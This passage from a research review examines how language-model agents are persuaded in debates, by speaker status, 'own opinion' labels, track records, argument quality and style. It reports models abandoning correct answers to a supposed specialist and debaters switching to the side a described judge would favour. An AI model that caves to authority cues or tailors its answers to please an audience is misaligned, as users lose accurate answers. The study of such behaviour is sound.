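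Qwen's internal state contained information about the speaker's title, even though the title barely changed which answer the model preferred. A simple statistical test on that state, taken just before the answer, could tell the professor from the ordinary person with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Text labelled as the reader's own

Qwen and Llama responded more to whether a text was labelled as the agent's own opinion or a peer's than to any label of rank or record. In debate prompts, Batra and colleagues swapped the text marked as the agent's own previous opinion with the text marked as a peer's. Marking the peer's text as the agent's own moved the margin towards it by 0.749 logits in Qwen, 1.086 in Llama and 1.302 in Gemma. The odds of the answer in that text roughly doubled in Qwen, tripled in Llama and rose 3.7-fold in Gemma. Moving the text to another place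 in the prompt changed the margin by at most 0.032 logits.

The models thus gave the same words more weight when the prompt presented them as the model's own. This seems to conflict with *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which found that agents more often give too much weight to a peer's answer than to their own. In cases where two agents disagreed, the researchers compared how often an agent adopted its peer's previous answer with how often it repeated its own. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, the rate of adopting the peer's answer was 61 percentage points higher. When the researchers removed the labels that distinguished the agent's response from its peer's, the difference fell to 2 points.

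The "self" label increased a text's influence in one study, while labels shifted agents towards the peer in the other. Batra and colleagues forced an answer before the agent had written anything, while the other team counted the answers agents gave after writing a full response. An agent might at first favour the text marked as its own and then move towards the peer's answer as it writes, particularly if the prompt asks for an update. The models and prompts also differed, so only a study that takes both measurements in the same debates could settle whether timing explains the different results.

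### Why studies of status disagree

Batra and colleagues found that a professorship had almost no effect in two of three models, while Vijjini and colleagues found an advantage for high status in all six of theirs. Part of this difference comes from the units used to report the effects. If two answers are equally probable, the 0.077-logit effect in Qwen would raise the probability of the peer's answer from 50 to about 52 per cent, which is close to the two-point gap for high status in some larger models. The 0.793-logit effect in Gemma would raise it to about 69 per cent.

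A third study, *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026), tested whether models are more likely to change their answers when the same argument is attributed to a specialist. Models received yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They then read a two-sentence argument for the opposite answer, attributed either to another assistant or to an assistant specialised in the field. The specialist label raised the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points in GPT-4o mini, 5.6 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increases were smaller in four newer models, at 1.2 points for Grok 4.5, 2.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 2.4 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The pooled increase for these four was 2.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 3.3.

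A five-point effect requires a shift of at least 0.2 logits, which lies between Batra and colleagues' results for Qwen and Gemma. The studies are therefore compatible if a title usually has a small effect that varies widely between models. Vijjini and colleagues' larger gaps may also include the effect of status on the persuader's writing and on the target.

The wording of the comparison matters too. Tang and Lin compared a specialist with an assistant whose expertise the prompt left open, and they also varied how reliable the specialist sounded. These are the percentages of answers that changed when the specialist gave only the opposite answer, without an argument:

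| Model | Specialist | Specialist with a track record | Specialist who "may be wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.6 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Mentioning a good record added less than one might expect from Batra and colleagues' results, and its effect was statistically significant in only two of the five models. This may be because the word "specialist" already suggests a good record. Mentioning possible error had a larger effect in three of the models, which fits the finding that a poor record can cancel out the effect of a professorship.

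Giving a cue more authority may not measurably increase its effect. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents from eight models followed a stated norm in 80 to 88 per cent of cases, and conformity did not consistently rise with the authority behind the norm. A casual mention by a few people worked about as well as an order from an executive. When agents follow the weakest cue this often, a stronger one has little room to increase conformity.

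### When deferring to a record is reasonable

A chemist's gender or race is no evidence about whether a particular answer in chemistry is right, so an agent that responds to it is making a mistake. A record of past answers can be evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the agents disagree, so exactly one is right. If the peer is right with probability *r* on such questions and the reader with probability *a*, then

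P(only the peer is right) − P(only the reader is right) = *r* − *a*

A reader that knows nothing else about the question should adopt the peer's answer when *r* is greater than *a*. For example, suppose that out of 100 questions both agents are right on 60, only the peer on 20, only the reader on 10 and neither on 10. The peer's accuracy is 80 per cent and the reader's is 70. They disagree on 30 questions, and the reader gets 20 of these right if it defers and 10 if it keeps its own answers.

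The peer's record therefore has to be better than the model's own, not just good. Batra and colleagues described a peer's record as strong, but gave no figure and did not compare it with the model's. Shifting towards that peer's answer makes sense, but nobody can say whether the shift was the right size.

The reader can also do better than always deferring or always refusing if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. Tang and Lin work out how selective it has to be. If it changes a share *b* of its wrong answers and a share *h* of its correct ones, then on yes-or-no questions

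change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

This is positive only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For example, a reader that is right 90 per cent of the time would have to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one.

GPT-4o mini fell far short of this in the test with identical arguments. It initially answered 91.8 per cent of questions correctly. After the specialist's argument, it corrected 70.0 per cent of its errors but abandoned 27.7 per cent of its correct answers. The corrections added 5.7 points to its accuracy and the abandoned answers removed 25.4, for a net loss of 19.7 points. Most of that loss came from the disagreement and the argument, since accuracy was only 4.9 points lower with the specialist label than with an anonymous speaker.

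The size of the loss also depends on the test's design. The supposed specialist always argued against the model's first answer, so it was right only when the model was wrong, which was about 8 per cent of the time. A real specialist would be right more often, so deferring to one would cause a smaller loss. Deferring was still a mistake, because the model had the excerpt and could have checked the argument against it.

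Yielding more to an expert is easier to justify when the model is unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compares how often models gave in to users who claimed different levels of expertise. When users claimed more expertise, GPT-5.4's rate of yielding rose more steeply with its uncertainty. Greater claimed expertise made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B more likely to yield whether or not they were uncertain. GPT-5.4 came closer to using expertise as evidence, though an unsupported claim to be an expert is weak evidence.

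An agent's record also has to come from the right kind of task, because an agent that is reliable in mathematics may still fail at looking up facts (*Σ-Mem*, 2026). Experimenters can write any record into a prompt, but an agent can also infer its peers' records from their earlier answers and the results. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used such a history to pick the most reliable of four peers in over 90 per cent of cases on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the harder GPQA questions, two small Qwen models did so in 40 to 52.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

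A model that knows which peer is reliable may still trust it too much or too little. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios where they could delegate work, check it or pay for safeguards. The rules specified every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97 per cent of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62 per cent. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep the basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure, so they adjusted in the right direction but paid for too much protection both times.

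The wedding quarrel has no correct answer about who was to blame, so it is unclear what a track record would measure. A peer might have a record of agreeing with most human readers, or of giving the same verdict on similar cases. Deferring to a peer because it agrees with most readers makes sense if the goal is to predict what people would say, but a record of giving the same verdict shows only that the peer is consistent.

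## Separating a persuasive speaker from a yielding listener

Calling a peer a professor hardly affected Llama but had a marked effect on Gemma, so a speaker's success depends partly on which model reads the message. How well an argument works also depends on the model that reads it.

### Every persuader against every target

A researcher can separate the persuader's skill from the target's susceptibility by having every model debate every other model, and a copy of itself, on the same questions. Each cell in this invented example gives the percentage of debates in which the target adopts the persuader's answer.

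| | Target A | Target B | Target C | Persuader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 20 | 50 | 65 | 45 |
| Persuader B | 15 | 35 | 70 | 40 |
| Persuader C | 10 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Target's average | 15 | 45 | 60 | 40 |

Each model's row average measures how effective it is as a persuader, and its column average measures how susceptible it is as a target. The row averages differ by at most 10 points and the column averages by up to 45, so the outcome here depends far more on the target than on the persuader.

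A study that tested only a few pairings could easily rank the persuaders wrongly. A does at least as well as C against every target, but if A argued only with its own copy and C only with B, A would score 20 per cent and C would score 50.

The table also helps explain who wins a debate in which either side may yield. A would probably beat C often, mostly because A yields less. A's average as a persuader is only 10 points above C's, while its average as a target is 45 points below. Many of the disagreeable personas also owed most of their advantage to not yielding.

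If persuaders and targets contributed independently, the averages would predict every cell:

expected rate = persuader's average + target's average − overall average

For B persuading C, this gives 40 + 60 − 40 = 60 per cent, but the actual rate is 70. B and C each do 10 points better than expected against each other and 10 points worse against their own copies, which a ranking by averages does not show. This could happen if a model has already weighed the arguments its copy produces.

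A high column average doesn't prove that a target responds to arguments, because some targets change their answers without hearing any. A reflection control adds a row that records how often each target does this with no opponent. Suppose A, B and C switch to the other answer in 5, 10 and 40 per cent of these runs. Subtracting these rates from the column averages leaves 10, 35 and 20 points, which makes B the most susceptible target instead of C. The ranking of the persuaders stays the same, because all of them faced the same targets.

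*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured how often an agent changed its stance on a controversial claim and kept the new stance through eight unrelated interactions. Every persuasion tactic made these lasting changes more common than using no tactic with a GPT and a Mistral model, but with a Llama model they were most common without any tactic.

### How models rank in the two roles

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) fills in a table of this kind with real models. The target first rates its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) and writes a message about the claim. The persuader argues for the claim, whatever its own view, and the target gives a new rating after each argument. Short conversations contain one argument and long ones up to four. A conversation ends early if the target reaches 5. For each claim, every persuader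 faces the same opening message and rating from a given target.

The score divides the change in the rating by the largest change possible in that direction:

change = (final − first) / (5 − first), if agreement rises

change = (final − first) / (first − 1), if agreement falls

A target that moves from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, and one that moves from 2 to 1 scores −1. A model's effectiveness is the average score of the targets it argues with, and its susceptibility is its own average score as a target.

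With this score, a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 1 to 5. Opening ratings on contested claims clustered at 2 and 4. A target that often starts at 4 can therefore look more susceptible than one that often starts at 2, even if both move by only one point.

The first experiments used 961 claims on political, ethical and social issues. After a single argument, larger models were generally more persuasive, although GPT-4o mini did about as well. Llama 3.3 70B was the most susceptible to persuasion, and GPT-4o was comparatively resistant.

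With up to four arguments, persuasion increased overall. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were still the most effective persuaders, and Claude 3 Haiku was still the least effective. The ranking of targets changed more, with Claude 3 Haiku becoming the most susceptible and GPT-4o now yielding more than GPT-4o mini.

The ranking of targets by resistance changed again when persuaders defended false answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The two GPT models were over 50 per cent more resistant than the next most resistant target, while the persuaders' effectiveness stayed fairly stable. A statement such as "Llama is easy to persuade" therefore needs to specify the kind of claim and the length of the conversation.

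A model that is good at persuading others is not always good at resisting persuasion. Llama 3.3 70B was a strong persuader but also the easiest model to persuade after one argument. When the researchers later added four models to the long conversations, o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade.

Bozdag and colleagues asked each target model for its opening rating five more times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rating used in the debates matched its most common rating in only 16 per cent of cases, compared with 57 to 75 per cent for the other targets. When Llama appeared to be persuaded, it could therefore sometimes have been returning to its usual rating.

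The other difficulty is that the persuader may be the one who yields. In one conversation, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B had to persuade another copy that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. The target came to support the statement completely, but as a joke that a teacher could tell before giving the facts. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to check the ratings, classified the target's final message as neutral.

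Bozdag and colleagues attribute such cases to strong targets that pull weaker persuaders towards their own position. The two agents then agree on a milder claim, which is scored as a success for the persuader. As a check, the researchers had targets choose their stance on the original claim from a list. On false answers, the choice and the rating fell on the same side in 98 per cent of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 69 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's ratings therefore probably overstate its susceptibility to false answers.

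### Whether targets differ more than persuaders

The wide columns and narrow rows of the invented table resemble an early result from *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024). The paper tested eight models as both persuader and target on 100 ambiguous moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. The target chose an action, the persuader argued for the other over a four-turn conversation, and the target chose again with the conversation in its prompt.

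The models differed far more in how easily they yielded than in how well they persuaded. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. The largest models yielded least, but the researchers could not tell whether size mattered in general, partly because Claude 3 Haiku's size is unknown.

Besides changed decisions, they measured the change in how likely the target was to choose an action. They asked about each scenario in six wordings and averaged the absolute difference:

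change in likelihood = average of |*p*(after) − *p*(before)|

The absolute value removes the sign, so a target that moves away from the persuader's position scores as highly as one that moves the same distance towards it. Random variation in a target's answers also raises its score, so some of the difference between targets could come from how consistently they answer.

In a further test, Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku in scenarios where one action was clearly better. The average change was 0.06, compared with 0.49 in the ambiguous scenarios. Haiku therefore did not yield to just any argument. The comparison doesn't rule out random variation, however, because a model's answers probably vary most when the choice is close.

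Evidence on models released in 2026 is better for persuaders than for targets. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used GPT-4.1 mini wherever a test needed a target. Using a single target is enough to rank persuaders but cannot show how much targets differ.

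One of the nine tests adapted Bozdag and colleagues' procedure with 100 contested claims. Its ranking of persuaders was close to a ranking by general capability, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relationship. The order of persuaders stayed largely the same when Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the target with Claude Haiku 4.5 for twenty of the claims, with a correlation of 0.77 between the new ranking and the original.

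The ranking of persuaders changed with the task. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was only 0.25. Refusals explain some of this. In one test, models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it persuaded the target 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A capable persuader can therefore have a low average score because it declined the task.

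*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Newer models are not always more resistant, though, and in Tang and Lin's test, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in to a specialist's bare answer more often than GPT-4o mini did. That comparison covers one kind of message, and the test with fifteen models covers one main target, so neither can confirm that susceptibility still varies more than persuasive ability.

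### Arguing for a side the model already favours

A persuader's success may also depend on whether it agrees with the claim it is defending. Bozdag and colleagues' persuaders were more effective when they did. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examined this in debates before a judge, with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as debaters.

The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means an answer that a model gives consistently, which the researchers call a relatively weak measure of belief.

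Before some of the debates, a model could choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with its belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often abandoned their own belief and chose the side that such a judge would presumably prefer, but they rarely abandoned it when they had no description of the judge.

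The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the described character. The results therefore show how debaters adapt to an expected audience, but not whether adapting helps them win.

To compare the debaters fairly, Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both models argued each side of every question. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, three each, and the judge saw them in both orders. o3 was the strongest debater, winning over 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings. o3 was rated 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 was rated 12.9, so on the usual scale o3 would win about 64 per cent of their debates.

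The researchers then calculated separate ratings for debates in which a model defended its belief and debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their beliefs. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own opinion is another possible explanation. In the simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a question about 84 per cent of the time, regardless of who argued for it. Language models also share many opinions. If both debaters and the judge favoured the same side of each question, and the judge chose that side 84 per cent of the time whatever the debaters wrote, each debater would win 84 per cent of debates when defending its belief and 16 per cent when opposing it, even if it argued equally well for both sides.

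Having each debater argue both sides doesn't solve this problem, because the side a model believes in may still be easier to defend. A better test would record the judge's answer before the debate and look at questions where the judge initially disagrees with the debater's belief. If models still did better when defending their beliefs, the judge's initial agreement could not be the reason.

The quality ratings make the judge's opinion look more important. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same debater had written about the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat did not know which was which. For all four debaters, it rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

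The better-rated arguments were thus on the side that lost more often. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, although they question how far this idea from human psychology applies to models. A debater might also need to work harder to defend the less popular position, whether or not it believes that position. In either case, the verdicts and the ratings measure different things.

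Speaking order affected the verdicts too. In another set of debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying in each round, and it won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The strong agents in Xu and colleagues' teams, by contrast, had more influence when they spoke first. Before a judge, the second debater gets an extra chance to reply, and nobody can answer its last argument.

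### When a conversation reveals its outcome

The tables above compare answers before and after a conversation. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tried to find the point at which persuasion happens, using linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes as it reads a text and predicts something about the text from them. If *h* is the list of numbers at one point in the model, the probability that persuasion has succeeded is

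*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the predictions fit labelled examples. The language model does not change. The researchers trained their probes on roughly 100 conversations per category, all written by GPT-4o, using numbers from a late layer of Llama 3.2 3B as the inputs.

They then gave Llama two other collections of conversations, stopping after each turn to see how well the probe could predict the outcome. In the first collection, GPT models tried to persuade each other, usually over about 10 turns. The probe separated successful from unsuccessful conversations perfectly by the second-to-last turn. In the second, people tried to persuade each other to donate to charity over about 20 turns, and the predictions were best around the middle.

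This does not show that people make up their minds earlier than models, because the human conversations began with small talk and ended with goodbyes, which reveal little about the outcome. The models started persuading at once and stopped when they had a result. In one human conversation, the probe's estimate dropped sharply when the target refused to donate, then rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day.

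Direct measurements suggest that target models often change their position early. In Bozdag and colleagues' long conversations, most persuaders changed the target's rating most with their first and second arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), which tested nine models over three turns of persuasion, also found the first turn the most effective. A target can change its rating early but write nothing that makes the final outcome clear until the end.

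Jaipersaud and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the target's Big Five traits. In two example conversations, the target who refused to donate scored lower on agreeableness and higher on neuroticism for most of the conversation than the one who agreed. These estimates come from what the target says, so refusing can make the target look disagreeable. One target's estimated agreeableness, for example, fell after a clarifying question.

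The researchers also report that a target's extraversion is related to which appeals work on it, such as appeals to credibility or emotion. They found this by comparing the outputs of different probes. All the probes were applied to the same conversations, so their outputs could be related because they depend on the same words. To show that the target's personality makes a difference, a researcher would have to measure or assign the traits before the conversation and keep the persuader's messages the same.

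A probe can show that a model's internal state contains information about persuasion, but it can't prove that the model uses this information or that the information caused anyone to change their mind. Llama 3.2 3B was only reading conversations between other speakers, so the probe shows when an outside reader could predict the result. To find out what changes a target's answer, a researcher would have to alter the target's own internal state, as Batra and colleagues did when they copied a state from one run into another.

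## Testing whether argument quality or rhetorical style persuades

The reply that moved the first agent from 2 to 4 in the wedding quarrel contained a reason, a rating and particular wording. Any of these could have changed the agent's answer, and a researcher can find out which one did by changing them one at a time.

### Defining quality without looking at who won

Such a test requires a definition of a good argument. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses three dimensions that argumentation theorists commonly distinguish.

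An argument has logical quality if its premises, the statements offered in support of its conclusion, are worth accepting, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. If the conclusion is that the brother was to blame, "The wedding was in June" may be true but is irrelevant. "He refused to invite her partner" is relevant, but might not be sufficient if he could invite only ten guests.

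Rhetorical quality is an argument's ability to persuade its audience. It depends on the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, clear language, a suitable tone and a sensible order.

Dialectical quality is how much an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. The argument should be acceptable to the audience, move the discussion forward and answer objections. The second agent could give sound reasons for blaming the brother and still do poorly on this measure if it ignored the first agent's claim that attending a wedding is a family duty.

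Rhetorical quality means success with an audience, so it can't explain that success. If researchers call an argument better because it changed the target's answer, then "better arguments persuade" is true by definition, even for a target that always sides with the longest message. Dialectical quality has a milder form of the same problem because it depends partly on what the audience accepts.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to judge how well an argument's premises support its conclusion and answer the other side without knowing whether the argument convinced anyone. They can then compare the effect of quality with that of style, meaning wording and presentation that can change while the premises and conclusion stay the same. The logos scores in Liu and colleagues' study don't measure quality in this sense, because a text can appeal to reasoning constantly even if its reasoning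 is bad.

One option is to have people or models rate arguments without telling them the outcome. Ocampo and colleagues tested whether 12 open-weight models could reproduce human judgments of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Crowd workers had picked the better argument in each of 13,952 pairs on each dimension. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

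Across three runs, each model gave differing labels in fewer than 8 per cent of cases, so a model judge can be consistent while often disagreeing with people. Only one worker compared each pair, so how often people disagree with one another is unknown. Ratings can also conflict with verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the side that lost more often had the better-rated arguments.

Researchers don't need quality ratings if they add a flaw to a sound argument themselves, because they then know which version is worse regardless of how the target responds.

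### One argument through three tests

Suppose the story of the wedding also mentions that the brother invited his other siblings' partners. The target has given a rating of 2 and reads this message:

"Her brother invited the other siblings' partners but refused to invite hers, so he singled her out before she decided to stay away. My rating is 4."

The first test keeps the premises and changes the wording. A forceful version might read: "Her brother happily welcomed the other siblings' partners. He slammed the door on hers. So he plainly singled her out before she ever decided to stay away. My rating is 4." If the target switches to 4 more often after this version than after the original, the difference comes from style.

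The second test changes one premise so that it no longer supports the conclusion, and keeps the rest of the wording. The first sentence becomes "Her brother invited none of the other siblings' partners." He treated all the partners alike, so it no longer follows that he singled her out. The message is still as long and confident as before.

The new premise also contradicts the story. A target that accepts it as support for the conclusion is not following the argument. To test whether the target checks the argument against the story, the researcher can instead invent evidence that would support the conclusion if it were true, such as "He told a friend that he wanted to humiliate her."

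The third test removes parts of the message. The target might receive only "My rating is 4", or only the three sentences before it. In another version, it receives neutral filler of the same length.

These invented results show how the tests fit together:

| What the target reads | Targets that switch to 4 (%) |
|---|---|
| Filler | 10 |
| Rating only | 18 |
| Full message, broken premise, plain wording | 34 |
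| Full message, sound, plain wording | 40 |
| Full message, broken premise, forceful wording | 40 |
| Full message, sound, forceful wording | 46 |

Compared with filler, the sound, plainly worded message raises the share of targets persuaded by 30 percentage points. The rating alone accounts for 8 of those points, and adding the reasons accounts for the other 22. Unsound reasons would have produced 16 of those 22, so the argument's soundness adds only 6 points, the same as forceful wording.

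A researcher would need about 1,200 independent runs of each version for a six-point difference to be three times its standard error. Those runs should cover many disputes and arguments, since one flaw may be unusually easy to spot. The description of the speaker should stay the same, and the tests should include arguments for both sides.

Each test has a weakness. "Plainly" expresses more certainty than the original wording, so the forceful version slightly changes the argument as well as the style. A broken premise can make a message read oddly, and the target may react to that without following the logic. Removing the reasons shortens the message, so the comparison with filler matters. The rewriting task in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* resembles the first test, but only if the rewritten text keeps its meaning.

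### Taking a peer's message apart

Batra and colleagues applied the third test to agents that revise their own answers in a debate. They chose cases in which at least one peer disagreed with the target's opening answer. The target then read the peers' full responses, only their final answers, their reasoning without the line that stated the final answer, or no peer responses at all. They forced the target to answer immediately and measured how far each type of peer response moved the adoption margin towards the peer's answer, compared with no peer responses.

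These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, in logits except for the last column:

| Questions | Full response | Answer alone | Reasoning alone | Reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 69% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 2.86 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 66% |
| Values and moral judgment | 1.97 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 70% |
| Safety and refusal | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 72% |

The share is the effect of the reasoning divided by the sum of the two separate effects. For the first row, suppose Qwen initially favours its own answer by four to one. The peer's bare answer would reduce those odds to about 2.2 to one, and the reasoning alone to about 1.1 to one. The full response would change them to about 1.8 to one in favour of the peer.

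Reasoning also had the larger share in the other models, at 60 per cent in Gemma across all questions and 66 per cent in Llama on the questions about values. Gemma moved much further than Qwen overall, by 5.23 logits after a full response.

The effect of giving a model an answer without an argument depended on the question. In Qwen, the effect was 2.1 logits on academic problems and zero in scenarios that tested whether a model would deceive. Seeing the answer to an academic problem may help the model recognise a solution it had missed, though the experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

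The effects of the answer and the reasoning are not as separate as they appear in the table. The researchers deleted the line with the final answer, but the remaining reasoning usually leads to it. In the problem about gems, an agent that reads "175 + 140 + 280" can calculate the answer, 595. Some of the influence credited to reasoning may therefore come from the answer.

Such an overlap would fit the results for Gemma, where the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning added up to 0.43 logits more than the effect of the full response. On knowledge questions, the excess was 1.77 logits, as if the same information had been counted twice. In Llama, the effect of the full response was 0.69 logits larger than the two separate effects combined, so the answer and the reasoning seem to have reinforced each other. Qwen was the only model in which the separate effects added up almost exactly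 to the full effect.

In another experiment, Batra and colleagues replaced a peer's written message with its internal state, taken just before it answered. Copying this state into a target running on a different model moved the target at most 11 per cent as far as the peer's written response did. The text may have conveyed more than the peer's conclusion, but the copying also lost information between models.

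The timing of answer changes fits the finding that the peer's reasoning matters. When agents were made to choose before writing any reasons, their choice matched their new answer more often in debate than under reflection. This difference might have arisen because agents changed their answers on different questions in the two conditions, so Batra and colleagues also compared only the questions on which agents changed their answers in both. The gap hardly shrank, and was 41 percentage points in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 36 in Gemma.

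Forced choices also do not simply favour whatever answer an agent ends up giving, because the rate at which they matched the later answer differed between reflection and exchanges with peers. When agents kept their previous answer, the forced choice matched it in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, with or without peers.

When Qwen changed its answer on moral trade-offs or questions about ethical theories, the new answer was fixed before it began writing in 75 to 78 per cent of cases. On questions of verifiable knowledge, this was true of every change, but there were only 60 such questions. Much of the persuasion therefore happened while Qwen was reading, so a researcher who wants to know whether argument quality matters should vary the message the target model reads.

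### Why influential reasoning need not be good reasoning

These comparisons are all between messages with and without reasoning, not between good and bad reasoning. Batra and colleagues used both strong and weak arguments in their experiment on the speaker's status and record, but they report only the effects of the speaker descriptions. "Strong" in their results refers to the speaker's track record, so the study doesn't show whether strong arguments moved the models further than weak ones.

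The reasoning could have persuaded targets for reasons other than its quality. It made the message longer, repeated or implied the answer, and presented it in orderly steps with the vocabulary of the subject, all of which a flawed argument can also do. In the invented table, adding flawed reasoning to the rating persuaded another 16 per cent of targets.

Real models also yield to flawed arguments. In Tang and Lin's study, GPT-4o mini abandoned more than a quarter of its correct answers after a supposed specialist argued for a wrong one in two sentences. Argument quality may still have had an effect, because sound arguments of the same length might have persuaded the model more often.

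The evidence on whether longer arguments are more persuasive is mixed. Batra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ko and colleagues in which accuracy fell when agents encountered long arguments for wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' extraverted agents wrote more than the introverted ones but did not consistently gain influence. An agent can lengthen an argument by adding new reasons or repeating old ones, so an experiment on length has to keep the reasons the same.

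Questions with an answer key are poorly suited to the second test. Suppose a peer gives the correct total of 595 gems but makes a mistake in its working. The target may adopt 595 because seeing the number led it to redo the sum correctly, in which case it was right to ignore the flaw. If the total is wrong, there is no fully sound argument for it to compare with the flawed one. Moral questions are better suited because a researcher can write a reasonable argument for each side and then add a flaw to both.

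### Legal arguments before a model judge

The clearest attempt to separate content from form is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which tests judges that have no position to defend. It uses 15 appeal cases on which the real judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument for each side and decided who should win.

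Every advocate argued both sides, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the arguments. The most successful advocate beat the least successful in 63 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis use the advocate's identity as a proxy for the quality of its arguments, but they chose these models because an earlier trial had shown that some were more persuasive than others. The win rates therefore show that judges favour some advocates, but not that they favour better arguments.

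Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the model judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs (kappa = 0.116), so their choices are a weak standard for evaluating the model judges. They were also predicting persuasion, so even perfect agreement would not have measured logical quality.

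Suttle and Lillis then tested content more directly by having an advocate compete with itself. One version had read only the facts and the central legal question, while the other had also read a summary of the arguments from the real case, which skilled lawyers had presumably chosen well. The table shows how often the better-informed version won.

| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate (%) | GPT-5.1 as advocate (%) |
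|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68.0 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8 | 54.4 |

The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, but only the 68 per cent win rate was statistically significant by itself. If the extra information made no difference and the match-ups were independent, the probability of that version coming out ahead in all eight would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. But the match-ups were not independent, because they all used the same 15 cases and the same two advocates.

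GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, with average win rates of 61 and 54 per cent respectively, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had missed more of the good points. Content therefore probably mattered, but not much. The summary could also have improved the form of the arguments by supplying legal vocabulary, and because it covered both sides, each advocate could see which objections to expect.

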